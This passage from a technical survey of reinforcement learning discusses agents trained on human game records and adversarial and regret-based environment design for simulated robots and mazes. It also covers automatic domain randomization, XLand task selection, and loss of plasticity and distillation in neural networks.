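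None of these studies measured how a change in rules or popular strategies affects an agent's performance, either. Metamon's first agents played people only a few months after their data ended, in formats that hardly change. During the trial, the final agent's estimated chance of beating a random player of the first generation reached 79.9% and then fell over the next 100 games. It fell because the agent's opponents changed, rather than their strategies. A tournament had required top players to create new accounts, so the agent was meeting experts with beginners' ratings.

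VGC would allow a better test. The format that Angliss and colleagues used lets a creature change its type mid-battle, while Yu's has a different special move, Mega Evolution. Researchers could train an agent on one format's records, then measure how much worse it plays in the next format and how many new battles it needs to recover.

### Whose games are in the archive

An archive of recorded games reflects who plays and which games they save. People who play the oldest Pokémon generations have sought out a difficult game, and Grigsby and colleagues found few casual players among them. Players also tend to save battles because they were official, instructive or funny. An agent trained on these records may be better prepared for enthusiasts than for other players.

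Rare situations are also a problem. Metamon's agents sometimes began making nonsensical decisions in long battles, especially when the opponent had a rare team or an uncommon strategy. They also did worse in the less popular formats, which had fewer replays. Yu guards against one version of this problem when his agent guesses an opponent's hidden statistics. The agent takes most of its candidates from human teams but reserves some for unusual builds.

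Human skill limits agents trained only by imitation more than agents that go on to learn by reinforcement. Clones often play worse than the people they copy, as Bakhtin and colleagues note for chess, Go and Diplomacy. Diplodocus and Metamon's final agent both played much better than their clones. However, anchoring an agent strongly to human play can hold it back where human players are wrong. The two-player version of DORA became superhuman without any human games.

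Finally, most of these people did not play to train an agent. Metamon's early data came from replays that someone had chosen to save, but its newer pipeline downloads battles in the 15 minutes before Showdown deletes them, whether or not the players wanted to keep them. Agents on the ladder also affect the community they learn from. Showdown's players use statistics on team choices to judge rule changes, and enough games by programs could distort those statistics. Yu plans to release his code without the part that connects to the live ladder, and to withhold the trained networks while people still compete in that format.

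## Simulated robots and mazes: training against an adversary that sets the conditions

Unlike Diplomacy and Pokémon, many tasks have only one agent, such as making a robot walk or finding the way through a maze. Researchers can add a second agent just to make training harder. This adversary pushes the robot off balance or builds the maze, and it usually earns more reward when the first agent does badly. The main alternative is domain randomization, which sets the conditions at random without training a second agent.

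### Pushing a robot off balance

A simulator never matches reality exactly. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that many of these mismatches act like extra forces. For example, a floor with more friction than expected pushes back on a robot's foot at each contact. An agent that has learned to withstand a wide range of pushes might therefore also cope with a heavier body or a different floor.

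In their method, the agent's policy $\mu$ controls the robot's joints, and the adversary's policy $\nu$ applies forces at chosen points, such as the foot of a one-legged hopping robot. Both observe the state $s_t$ and act at every time step. The objective is

$$\max_{\mu}\,\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t^1, a_t^2)\Big]$$

where $a_t^1$ is the agent's action, $a_t^2$ the adversary's, and $r$ the ordinary reward for the task. The adversary receives $-r$, so the game is zero-sum. The two learn in turn. The agent trains for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary trains against the frozen agent, and the cycle repeats.

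Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated tasks and compared them with policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary. In tests without disturbances, the best policy trained with an adversary scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, and the best trained without one scored 5,093. On a two-legged walker the scores were 5,854 and 5,418, and on the other three tasks they were about equal. They then changed the mass of the robot's torso and the friction of the floor to values that neither set of policies had trained with. The policies trained with an adversary kept more of their reward in most combinations.

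The agents in the comparison had trained without any disturbance, so these results don't show whether the adversary has to learn or whether random pushes would have helped just as much. Small changes in mass and friction can also be too easy a test. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) used much larger changes than earlier work because ordinary reinforcement learning already withstood the smaller ones.

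### Learning to cancel one adversary

An agent can overfit to its adversary, just as it can to any other training opponent. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, explain this with a robot walking east while an adversary controls a crosswind. If the adversary learns to blow from the north, the robot learns to push north just enough to cancel the wind, and its score recovers. But it now pushes north whether or not the wind is blowing, so it may fall over when the wind stops, and a wind from the south would be even worse.

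Making the adversary's policy random does not solve the problem. The robot needs to prepare for a strong wind that blows from the same side for a whole episode, without knowing which side. A standard random policy adds fresh noise to each push, so even strong gusts roughly cancel out over time. Training against a steady wind from an unknown side requires a mixture of two different policies, which a single standard adversary cannot represent.

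The same argument applies to choosing a fair comparison. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) compares a new adversarial method for simulated pendulums with several others, including a controller trained with random sideways forces, which is the comparison Pinto and colleagues left out. The tests remove all the adversaries and either apply a constant force or change the pendulum's mass. However, the simulator redraws the random force at every step, which is poor preparation for a constant push. Drawing one force per episode would give random training a better chance.

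Vinitsky and colleagues instead train several adversaries at once, each starting from a different random network, and draw one for each episode. Each adversary learns only from its own episodes. If the robot becomes too good at cancelling the north wind, another adversary can gain by blowing from the south. The robot then has to learn to walk in both winds.

To check for overfitting, the researchers paired agents with adversaries from other training runs, much as Lanctot and colleagues had paired players from separate runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three adversaries generally coped with those from every run. This could mean that the adversaries were weaker, so the researchers also ran eight tests in which some parts of the robot's body had unusually high friction and the rest unusually low.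 The table gives the average reward over ten training runs.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Having several adversaries helped the hopper a lot and the half-cheetah somewhat, but it made almost no difference to the ant. The improvement from one adversary to three is fairly good evidence that variety helps, because all the agents trained for the same number of simulated steps and a single adversary keeps changing just as several do. The defenders in Go's iterated adversarial training lacked this variety, because they faced one new adversary at a time.

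The hopper's scores rose as adversaries were added, up to three, and then tended to fall, perhaps because each adversary got less practice. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports that agents cope better with changed mass and friction when only the most harmful adversaries in the population keep learning.

Domain randomization did best on two of the three robots. It had an advantage because its agents had trained with varied mass and friction, and the tests also varied friction. But on the half-cheetah it did much worse than training with no variation. The agent had learned to do well at low friction and performed worse elsewhere, even though it had trained on the whole range. When Vinitsky and colleagues moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. It can work very well, but someone has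 to choose a suitable range. Training against adversaries doesn't require that choice, although someone still has to set a limit on the adversaries' strength.

### When the adversary becomes too strong

Training in turns can also fail completely. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) studied it in linear-quadratic control, a standard test case in control theory where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the forces, and the penalties are quadratic. They found that letting each side greedily improve in turn can easily destabilize the system, so that errors no longer die out.

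A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be how far a robot is from its balanced position, starting at 1. The controller pushes back with force $kx$ and the adversary pushes outwards with force $lx$, so that

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - k + l)\,x_t$$

The robot recovers only if $1-k+l$ lies between −1 and 1. At each step the controller receives a penalty of $x^2 + (kx)^2$, where the first term is for the error and the second is for its own effort. The adversary receives the same amount as a reward, minus a penalty of $3(lx)^2$ for its force.

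The controller first trains without an adversary. Its best choice is $k = 0.618$, because a larger $k$ would increase effort by more than it reduced error. With this choice, the error shrinks at each step to 38% of its previous size.

The controller is now frozen while the adversary trains. The adversary's total payoff is 1.6 at $l = 0$, 2.3 at $l = 0.4$ and 8.4 at $l = 0.6$. It rises without limit as $l$ approaches 0.618, where the error stops shrinking. Each improvement for the adversary therefore brings the system closer to instability.

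If the adversary's last update went past 0.618, the error grows at every step and the total cost is infinite. A small change to $k$ can leave it infinite, so on the controller's next turn the cost may not show which way to adjust $k$.

A stable solution exists at $k = 0.823$ and $l = 0.274$, where the error shrinks to 45% of its previous size at each step and neither side can gain by changing alone. Training in turns misses this solution because the controller first settles on a value that leaves too little margin against the adversary.

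Zhang, Hu and Başar propose other training procedures and analyse whether they converge. A NeurIPS reviewer praised their method for keeping the controller stable while it learns, but noted that fully linear systems are rare in practice. Their paper proves that training in turns can fail even in a simple setting, but does not show how often this happens with simulated robots.

The danger is greatest when a system is hard to stabilize. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that a powerful adversary is easier to learn for such a system than a stable controller, and that training against it can make the policy less robust. Pinto and colleagues had also warned that an unreasonably strong adversary could always prevent the agent from completing the task.

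### Mazes that nobody can solve

An adversary that builds mazes can easily make the task impossible by walling off the goal. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by changing the builder's reward. In unsupervised environment design, people specify which features of a task can vary, such as the positions of the walls, and a program chooses their values for each training episode.

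Suppose the builder can choose among three mazes. A second agent is also learning and plays the same mazes, with these scores:

| Maze | Agent's score | Second agent's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the builder is rewarded only when the agent fails, it will choose the walled-off goal every time, and the agent will learn nothing. If it is instead rewarded for the gap between the two agents' scores, an impossible maze earns it no reward, because both agents fail. It will choose the winding corridor, which the second agent has shown to be solvable. Once the first agent also scores 0.8 there, the gap closes and the builder has to find another maze, which produces an autocurriculum.

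The gap is an estimate of regret, which is how much worse an agent does than the best possible policy in the same environment:

$$\text{regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} U(\pi', \theta) - U(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ describes the environment, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $U$ is the expected reward. Nobody knows the best policy for most environments, so the second agent substitutes for it.

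Minimising regret and maximising the worst-case score also lead to different choices when every environment is solvable in principle. Dennis and colleagues give an example in which one policy scores 0 in both of two environments, while another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximising the worst-case score selects the first policy, since 0 is better than −1. But that policy's largest regret is 100, compared with 1 for the other, so minimising the largest regret selects the second policy.

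In another of their examples, one policy scores 75 in each of five environments. Five other policies each score 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, with each policy failing in a different environment. Domain randomization would select one of these five because their average is 80, despite the complete failure in one environment. Minimizing the largest regret would select the first policy, whose largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others. The half-cheetah trained with domain randomization had a similar problem, although its average was poor too.

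### PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues call their method Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED). The builder places the agent, the goal and then up to 50 walls on a 13 by 13 grid. Both agents try the maze several times. The builder's reward is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score. The second agent also trains to widen this gap, while the first trains to close it.

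Agents get more reward for reaching the goal quickly, so the gap is largest when the second agent has an easy route that the first has not yet learned to find. The builder so does best with the easiest maze that the first agent fails. Dennis and colleagues prove that if all three reach an equilibrium in which the builder and second agent jointly play their best reply, the first agent minimizes its largest regret over all mazes. But they don't prove that training will reach such an equilibrium.

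The researchers tested agents on layouts drawn by people that the agents had not trained on, with five training runs and ten attempts per run. In Labyrinth, a difficult layout, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained with a purely hostile builder and 0% for those trained on random mazes. In Maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%. All three methods did well when the number of randomly placed walls varied, except that agents trained with the hostile builder did worse with 50 walls. PAIRED clearly helped with the difficult layouts, but its agents still failed most attempts, and a few hand-drawn mazes are a small sample.

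Dennis and colleagues also tested PAIRED with an adversary that pushes the hopper. They gradually raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's until the two were equal. The purely hostile adversary then made the task impossible, and the agent earned no reward for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible, and its agents coped better with new masses and friction. Here, training the adversary to maximize regret kept it from overpowering the agent, so no one had to tune its strength.

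### Varying the opponent and the arena together

In competitive games, the difficulty of an arena depends on the opponent. Open ground is dangerous against someone who attacks head-on, while winding corridors may favour a defender. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, show with these regrets why a program should choose the two together:

| Opponent | Arena 1 | Arena 2 | Arena 3 | Arena 4 | Average |
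|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A program that chooses the opponent and the arena separately, each by its average regret, selects opponent C in arena 3, where the regret is 0.4. It misses the agent's largest weakness, a regret of 0.6 against opponent A in arena 1, because that weakness doesn't show in either average.

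MAESTRO uses frozen past versions of the agent as opponents and keeps a separate store of arenas for each. It runs the agent in new random arenas without training on them, estimates its regret in each, and stores the arenas with the highest estimates. It favours the opponent whose store contains the arena with the highest estimated regret, but gives every other opponent some chance of being chosen. It then trains the agent against the chosen opponent in one of that opponent's stored arenas.

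MAESTRO freezes its opponents because earlier regret estimates might no longer be correct if the opponents kept learning. Freezing them lets it add new opponents and arenas as the agent improves while keeping the old estimates usable, although those estimates still need updating as the agent changes.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in a laser-tag game and in car racing. Its agents were more robust than those from several other methods against new opponents in human-designed arenas and on Formula 1 tracks. MAESTRO's agents trained only on random arenas, but they could also beat specialists trained directly on the test arena. This is consistent with the success of many-kitchen training in Overcooked.

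### Do regret estimates find useful mazes?

MAESTRO generates arenas at random and selects among them, rather than training a builder. It takes this approach from prioritized level replay, a single-agent method. A related method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to mazes with high regret estimates. All of these methods depend on those estimates being reasonably accurate.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they are, examining two common estimates. Positive value loss measures how far the agent's results exceed the reward its own network predicted, ignoring any shortfalls. MaxMC subtracts the predicted reward from the highest reward the agent has ever obtained in the maze.

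The researchers compared these estimates with a simple measure of how much an agent can still learn from a maze. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, its learnability is

$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is 0 for mazes that the agent always or never solves, and it peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time.

In a simulated task where a wheeled robot has to reach a goal without hitting anything, MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, and positive value loss correlated only weakly. Agents already succeeded in 84–85% of attempts at the mazes stored by level replay and 94–97% at those stored by ACCEL. For both methods, the average learnability of the stored mazes was at most 0.02. These methods therefore spent much of their training on mazes that the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicts rewards poorly because it sees only part of its surroundings.

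The paper's own method, sampling for learnability, simply measures success rates. In the robot task, it tests the current policy on 5,000 random mazes after every 50 training updates, then trains on the 100 with the highest learnability. The selected mazes had an average learnability of 0.22.

### Testing on the worst mazes

Rutherford and colleagues also changed how to test robustness, because a few hand-drawn mazes are an arbitrary sample and an average over random mazes can hide rare failures. They generate 10,000 random solvable mazes and run each agent ten times in every one. They then take the mazes where that agent did worst, such as the worst 1%, and run it again in those before reporting its success rate, since some mazes rank among the worst only through bad luck.

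With four robots sharing a map, no regret-based method beat domain randomization. With a single robot, the methods had similar average success rates, but sampling for learnability did better on the worst mazes. In Minigrid, a grid-world task like the one Dennis and colleagues used, most methods did about equally well on the hand-drawn mazes, and sampling for learnability again did best on the worst random ones. It also beat domain randomization and level replay in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with millions of tasks modelled on those in XLand. When the researchers halved the maximum number of walls in Minigrid, domain randomization did about as well as the more elaborate methods.

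The comparison was fairly careful. The researchers used five or ten training runs per method and, in the navigation task, tried more settings for level replay and ACCEL than for their own method. But two choices favour domain randomization. The researchers tuned the basic learning algorithm for it and reused those settings for every method, and they drew the test mazes from the same random generator as its training mazes. The test therefore measures rare failures on a familiar kind of maze rather than performance on a new kind. The researchers did not test PAIRED or MAESTRO. PAIRED estimates regret by comparing two agents, so the problem with predicted rewards does not directly apply to it.

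The same experiments also provide the best defence of regret. In the single-robot task, an agent trained using the failure rate, $1-p$, on mazes known to be solvable performed as well as one trained by sampling for learnability. On such mazes, the failure rate is close to true regret. When unsolvable mazes were allowed, the same score did badly because it favoured them, as a purely hostile builder would. The problem therefore seems to be the estimates of regret, not the idea of maximizing it. Level replay also improved when it used learnability as its score. However, sampling for learnability only works when each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, and it requires a simulator fast enough to test thousands of mazes between updates.

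Sampling for learnability and domain randomization use the same maze generator, so the gain comes from selecting mazes to suit the agent's current ability. Changing the selection during training may help, since the researchers found that refreshing the mazes less often gave worse results. But less frequent refreshing also means that the agent trains on fewer different mazes, so reduced variety could also explain the worse results.

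*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that still uses one of the estimates Rutherford and colleagues criticized, positive value loss, to choose among many parallel sequences of training environments. Its results could therefore depend on how well the agent predicts its own reward. Plain randomization over a well-chosen range has worked well at large scale, both in Gigaflow's simulated traffic and in the randomly generated Overcooked kitchens of 2025. Neither result shows that an adaptive builder would have done worse.

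## XLand and the robot hand: whether change during training helps in itself

In the maze experiments, choosing mazes to suit the agent's current ability sometimes worked better than drawing them at random from the same generator. The changing selection may have helped the agent, or it might have done just as well with the same mazes in a shuffled order. If order makes no difference, a team can collect its tasks and opponents once instead of adapting them to the agent during training.

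Every reinforcement learning run involves some change. An agent's policy determines which situations it reaches, so its data shift as it improves, even in a fixed environment. Many algorithms also train the network towards targets computed from its own predictions, and those targets change too. Experiments can therefore only compare runs with more change to runs with less.

### A robot hand with widening conditions

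In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a policy for a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation, then ran it on the real hand. Their method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single value for each condition, such as friction, gravity or cube size, and widens the range of values as the policy improves.

The program sets one condition to the edge of its range, draws the others at random from theirs, and counts how many goals the hand achieves. If the average count over several attempts exceeds an upper threshold, the program moves that edge outwards by a fixed step. If the average falls below a lower threshold, it moves the edge back. The researchers summarize the spread of all $d$ conditions as

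$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\big(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\big)$$

where $\phi_i^L$ and $\phi_i^H$ are the two ends of the range for condition $i$. Doubling every range raises $\mathcal{H}$ by 0.69.

They first tested the method by having the hand turn a block to a series of target orientations. A trial ended after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The table gives the average number of successes in 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones. The widths are geometric averages relative to a range the researchers had tuned manually. They are minimum values because $\mathcal{H}$ for that range is only an upper bound.

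| Training range | Training time | Relative width | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, tuned by hand | 13.8 days | 1 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Widening, early | 0.6 days | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Widening, middle | 4.4 days | 1.2 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Widening, late | 13.8 days | 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Widening, longest run | Longer, with more compute | 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

After equal training time, the policy trained on the widening range did much better on the real hand than the policy trained on the hand-tuned one. But its range had also become wider, so this comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the change or the variety. The researchers credit variety. They argue that a policy with memory cannot memorize a solution for every condition in a very wide range, so it learns to work out the current conditions as it goes. In simulation, the hand's first flip of a Rubik's cube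 took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at around 4 seconds. When the researchers changed the physics mid-trial, flips slowed and then sped up again.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested more directly whether changing the range during training helps. They took four ranges from different points in the widening runs and trained a new policy from scratch on each, keeping the range fixed. They then compared these policies with a widening run in simulation on the hand-tuned range. The widening run reached high scores much sooner than any of the fixed-range runs, and wider fixed ranges took longer to learn.

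This is good evidence that widening the ranges saves time, but the fixed ranges also produce a different mix of conditions. Suppose the ranges of ten conditions widen together in four equal stages, from ±1 to ±4. All ten conditions lie within ±1 in about 25% of the run's episodes. If the ranges are ±4 from the start, this happens in about one episode in a million, so the policy hardly ever gets an easy episode. A new policy trained on the widening run's episodes in shuffled order would still get the easy ones, and might learn almost as quickly. The researchers did not try this.

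Breadth also counted for little in their test, because the hand-tuned range was narrower on average than three of the four fixed ranges. They suspect that on a hard enough task, a policy trained from scratch on a wide range would never learn. If so, widening the range during training would be necessary rather than just faster, but they did not demonstrate this.

Ordinary software worked out the moves for the Rubik's cube, and the hand had to carry them out. With a cube that had built-in sensors, the best policy, which trained for months, completed a sequence as long as the hardest possible solution in two of ten trials. It completed none when it relied on cameras alone. The hand also kept working with a rubber glove on or with some fingers tied together, though the researchers did not measure how well.

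### Selecting tasks in XLand

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) varied the whole task in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, using XLand, a simulated 3D world built at DeepMind. Each task combines a landscape, a goal for every player, and up to two other players, who may cooperate or compete. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one.

Most tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard for an agent to learn from. The program therefore tests each task before using it, with ten runs by the agent and ten by a player that acts at random. It accepts the task only if the agent rarely scores very highly but reliably beats the random player, and the random player does badly. As the agent improves, different tasks pass the test. During training, the accepted games became more competitive and the opponents stronger, although nobody had programmed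 this progression.

The researchers then removed parts of the method and trained agents for 20 billion steps. They compared scores at the 10th percentile of the test games, which shows how an agent copes with games it finds difficult. Without task selection, this score was about 65% lower. Without population-based training, which copies the better agents in a group and adjusts their settings, it was about 20% lower. Population-based training adjusts the learning rate as well as the thresholds for accepting tasks, so the 20% drop does not isolate the effect of changing the thresholds.

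The 65% drop shows that selection was very important in XLand. The agents trained without selection drew on the same task generator, so they had access to the same variety, but they spent much of their time on tasks that taught them little. Some of the gain from selection may come from discarding useless tasks, and some from presenting the others at the right time. The comparison cannot separate these effects because it does not include an agent trained on the selected tasks in shuffled order.

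With the full method, the final agent earned some reward in every test task that a person could solve.

### AdA and the size of the task pool

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added hidden rules to XLand about what happens when objects touch. For example, two objects might disappear and a third appear in their place. The agent, AdA, gets several trials at each task and remembers earlier trials, so it can experiment and use what it finds.

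They compared three ways of choosing training tasks from the same pool: random sampling, a filter similar to the one in the original XLand, and prioritized level replay, which favours tasks with high estimated regret. Both selective methods clearly beat random sampling on held-out tasks. Level replay did best, especially when agents had more trials. The researchers ran each method only once because they had seen little variation between runs. As in XLand, selection changed both the mix of tasks and their order.

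A second experiment varied the size of the task pool. Agents that could draw on 25 billion tasks scored higher on the same kind of held-out tasks than agents limited to 200 million. The gap was particularly clear at the 20th percentile, and it was wider for a larger network. Because both groups used automatic task selection, this is much better evidence that variety helps than the other experiment is that change helps. The gains from extra teams in Pokémon and extra scenarios in driving levelled off much sooner. XLand agents may have kept benefiting from more tasks because those tasks differ in their goals and rules as well as their layouts.

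### What hide-and-seek agents carried over

Selecting tasks based on the agent's progress can produce an autocurriculum, but so can competition between agents, without a task selector. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams by self-play to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable objects. The teams developed a series of distinct strategies, each building on earlier ones, and learned to use objects as tools.

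To see whether these skills were useful elsewhere, the researchers trained the agents further on tests of abilities such as navigation, construction and remembering hidden objects. On some tests, hide-and-seek agents learned faster or finished with higher scores than agents that started from scratch or had first trained with a reward for exploring. But the differences were "not drastic", and Baker and colleagues conclude that much of what the agents had learned was too entangled with hide-and-seek to adapt easily.

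The agents kept learning in the new tasks, so these tests are not zero-shot. They also cannot isolate the effect of changing opponents, because the agents being compared had trained on entirely different experiences. The tests do show that a series of impressive new strategies in one game can transfer only modestly to other tasks.

### Lasting effects of early training

Change during training can also do harm. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) found in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that temporary changes in an agent's data can permanently affect how its network represents situations, which makes the agent generalize worse.

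The same problem appears outside reinforcement learning, where the effect of the order of training data is easier to study. In warm-starting, a network trains on part of a dataset and then on the full set. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) lists warm-starting among the cases where earlier training leaves a network less able to generalize to new inputs. A network that starts with the full dataset has the same variety without the change, so here the change is clearly harmful. Reinforcement learning differs in an important way, because an agent early in training often cannot earn any reward on a hard task, whereas a network learning from labelled images gets a useful correction from every example.

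### How a network loses plasticity

A network may also gradually lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause is that units become dormant, meaning they output zero for every input. A common type of unit outputs $\max(0, wx+b)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Suppose $x$ always lies between 0 and 1 and $w = 1$. With $b = -0.5$, the unit's output is positive when $x$ is above 0.5. If a sudden change in the data pushes $b$ to −2, the output is zero for every input. Small changes to $w$ or $b$ then make no difference to the output, so training has no signal for correcting them.

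Large weights are another reason networks lose their ability to learn. An update of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%. If weights keep growing while updates stay the same size, the network effectively learns more and more slowly. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* reports that raising the learning rate again can restore some of the lost ability. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes a theory in which changing data and targets shrink the learning signal and leave the network with fewer independent ways to adjust its outputs. Its remedy, which changes how much each training sample counts, improved learning across several algorithms and simulated tasks.

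In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2023) showed that networks trained on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence suffered severe loss of plasticity. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a few selected units to random values while the rest of the network continues to learn. They report that it solved the problem in their image tasks and in a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment.

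*Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recounts an experiment that showed the effect in a robot-like task, in which a simulated four-legged ant walked on ground whose friction kept changing. Trained with proximal policy optimization, the ant at first learned to adjust its gait to each change, but it adapted less well as training went on. Continual backpropagation combined with a penalty on large weights reduced the problem. Akkaya and colleagues had used a very small penalty of the same kind to stop the weights growing without limit during their long training runs.

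Loss of plasticity is different from poor robustness. An agent whose weights are fixed at deployment does not need to keep learning, and the ant experiment measured continued learning rather than zero-shot performance. But a network that loses plasticity partway through training will learn little from later opponents and tasks, however varied they are.

### Moving a policy into a fresh network

Igl and colleagues repeatedly transfer the current policy into a new, randomly initialized network, rather than repairing the existing one by resetting units as it trains. The new network learns from an already competent agent, so it never goes through the early changes that affected the old one. This improved generalization on the ProcGen and Multiroom benchmarks.

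The XLand teams used the same technique, called distillation. Bauer and colleagues tested it with two identical networks, training the first for 25 billion steps and then using it as a teacher for the second. The second network scored much higher than the first would have with continued training, even when they counted the teacher's experience toward its total. The gain was largest at the 20th percentile of test tasks, and further rounds helped less.

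The researchers suspect that the first network had learned poor representations early in training. Total experience was equal, so the result fits Igl and colleagues' finding that early training has lasting effects. But Bauer and colleagues also penalized large weights during distillation, which could explain some of the gain.

Distillation was even more important for the larger network. Trained from scratch, a network with 265 million parameters in its main component did much worse than one with 23 million. The larger network clearly overtook the smaller one when it spent its first 4 billion steps learning partly from it. In the original XLand, a fifth generation of agents that learned from the fourth also outperformed it after the same training time. However, the fifth generation also had an extra opponent to practise against, so distillation may not explain all of the improvement.

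These results suggest that changing the tasks during training can speed up learning but also damage the network. Distillation reduces the damage while keeping most of the speedup.

### Plasticity with several learning agents

If change causes loss of plasticity, agents that train alongside other learners should be especially vulnerable. *Plasticine* (2025), a collection of tools for studying the problem, assumes that the loss grows in proportion to how much the environment changes. *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation* (2026) points out that evidence from multi-agent training is still sparse. It also warns that teammates may become stuck in the first conventions they learn, as the agents in the lever game do.

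*MEAL* (2025) measured the effect of changing tasks directly by training several agents on a sequence of ten tasks and repeating the sequence many times. Performance declined with repetition, and the share of inactive units rose. The decline was notably smaller than in earlier studies, even though training lasted over 10 billion steps. The researchers conjecture that separate output layers for each task protected the shared part of the network.

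*Stagnant Neuron* (2026) describes a deliberately severe test. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and a table gives the reward they share. In the first table, rewards rise steadily towards the best pair of actions, which earns 4 points. The experimenters then switch to other tables in which a different pair is best. They designed these tables so that large weights left over from one would hinder learning in the next. The test is useful for comparing repairs, but it provides little evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary self-play, where opponents usually change gradually.

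### Forgetting and collapse

Training on changing data can also cause forgetting, a separate problem in which a network can still learn new skills well but overwrites old ones. The AlphaStar agents that played only against their latest copy forgot in this way, as did an agent in the tile-painting game.

A method that fixes one problem may not fix the other. Practice against old opponents preserves skills but does not revive dormant units. Distillation gives the policy a fresh network, but the new network cannot copy a skill that the old one has lost. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly reports that replacing the standard units with ones that respond to both positive and negative inputs helped agents keep learning, but new learning still interfered with old.

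Forgetting is not inevitable, however. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of their final agent during training and had every pair play hide-and-seek in 1,000 different landscapes. The agent kept improving from version to version as both hider and seeker, with no sign of forgetting. It had never trained on hide-and-seek or against these saved versions, but it had trained on many related goals, such as keeping another player in sight. This variety may have preserved the skills it needed.

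Kujur (2026), in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, describes a more sudden failure that looks like forgetting but has another cause. Two players learned Kuhn poker by self-play. Halfway through, Kujur removed the first player's option to bet, so that player could only check and then fold. The player's average result fell from −0.041 to −0.926 points per hand within about four hands. When the player could still choose whether to call or fold, the average fell only to −0.065.

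The collapse happens because the other player learns to bet every time and collect the stake. The same restriction hurt the first player far less against an opponent that did not learn, with a result of −0.228. When Kujur restored the missing moves, the first player recovered within four hands, so it had not lost its skills or its ability to learn. These players stored their values in tables, which have no network units to go dormant. The study shows how quickly a learning opponent can exploit a helpless player, but it provides little evidence about whether changing opponents damage an agent.

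Kujur's reported average result got worse as the population of opponents grew, from −0.275 with three policies to −0.418 with five and −0.598 with fifteen, although Kujur also claims that results improve steadily with larger populations. All three results were better than that of ordinary self-play.

### Which comparisons separate change from variety

The table sorts the main comparisons by what differed between the agents or networks.

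| Comparison | Variety | Change | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akkaya and colleagues: widening or hand-tuned range | Different | Different | Widening |
| Akkaya and colleagues: widening or fixed ranges from the same method | Similar range, different mix | Different | Widening, in speed |
| Stooke and colleagues: selected or random tasks | Same generator, different mix | Different | Selected |
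| Bauer and colleagues: selected or random tasks | Same pool, different mix | Different | Selected |
| Bauer and colleagues: large or small task pool | Different | Similar | Large pool |
| Baker and colleagues: hide-and-seek or other prior training | Different | Different | Hide-and-seek, modestly |
| Warm-starting or full dataset from the start | Same full dataset | Different | Full dataset |

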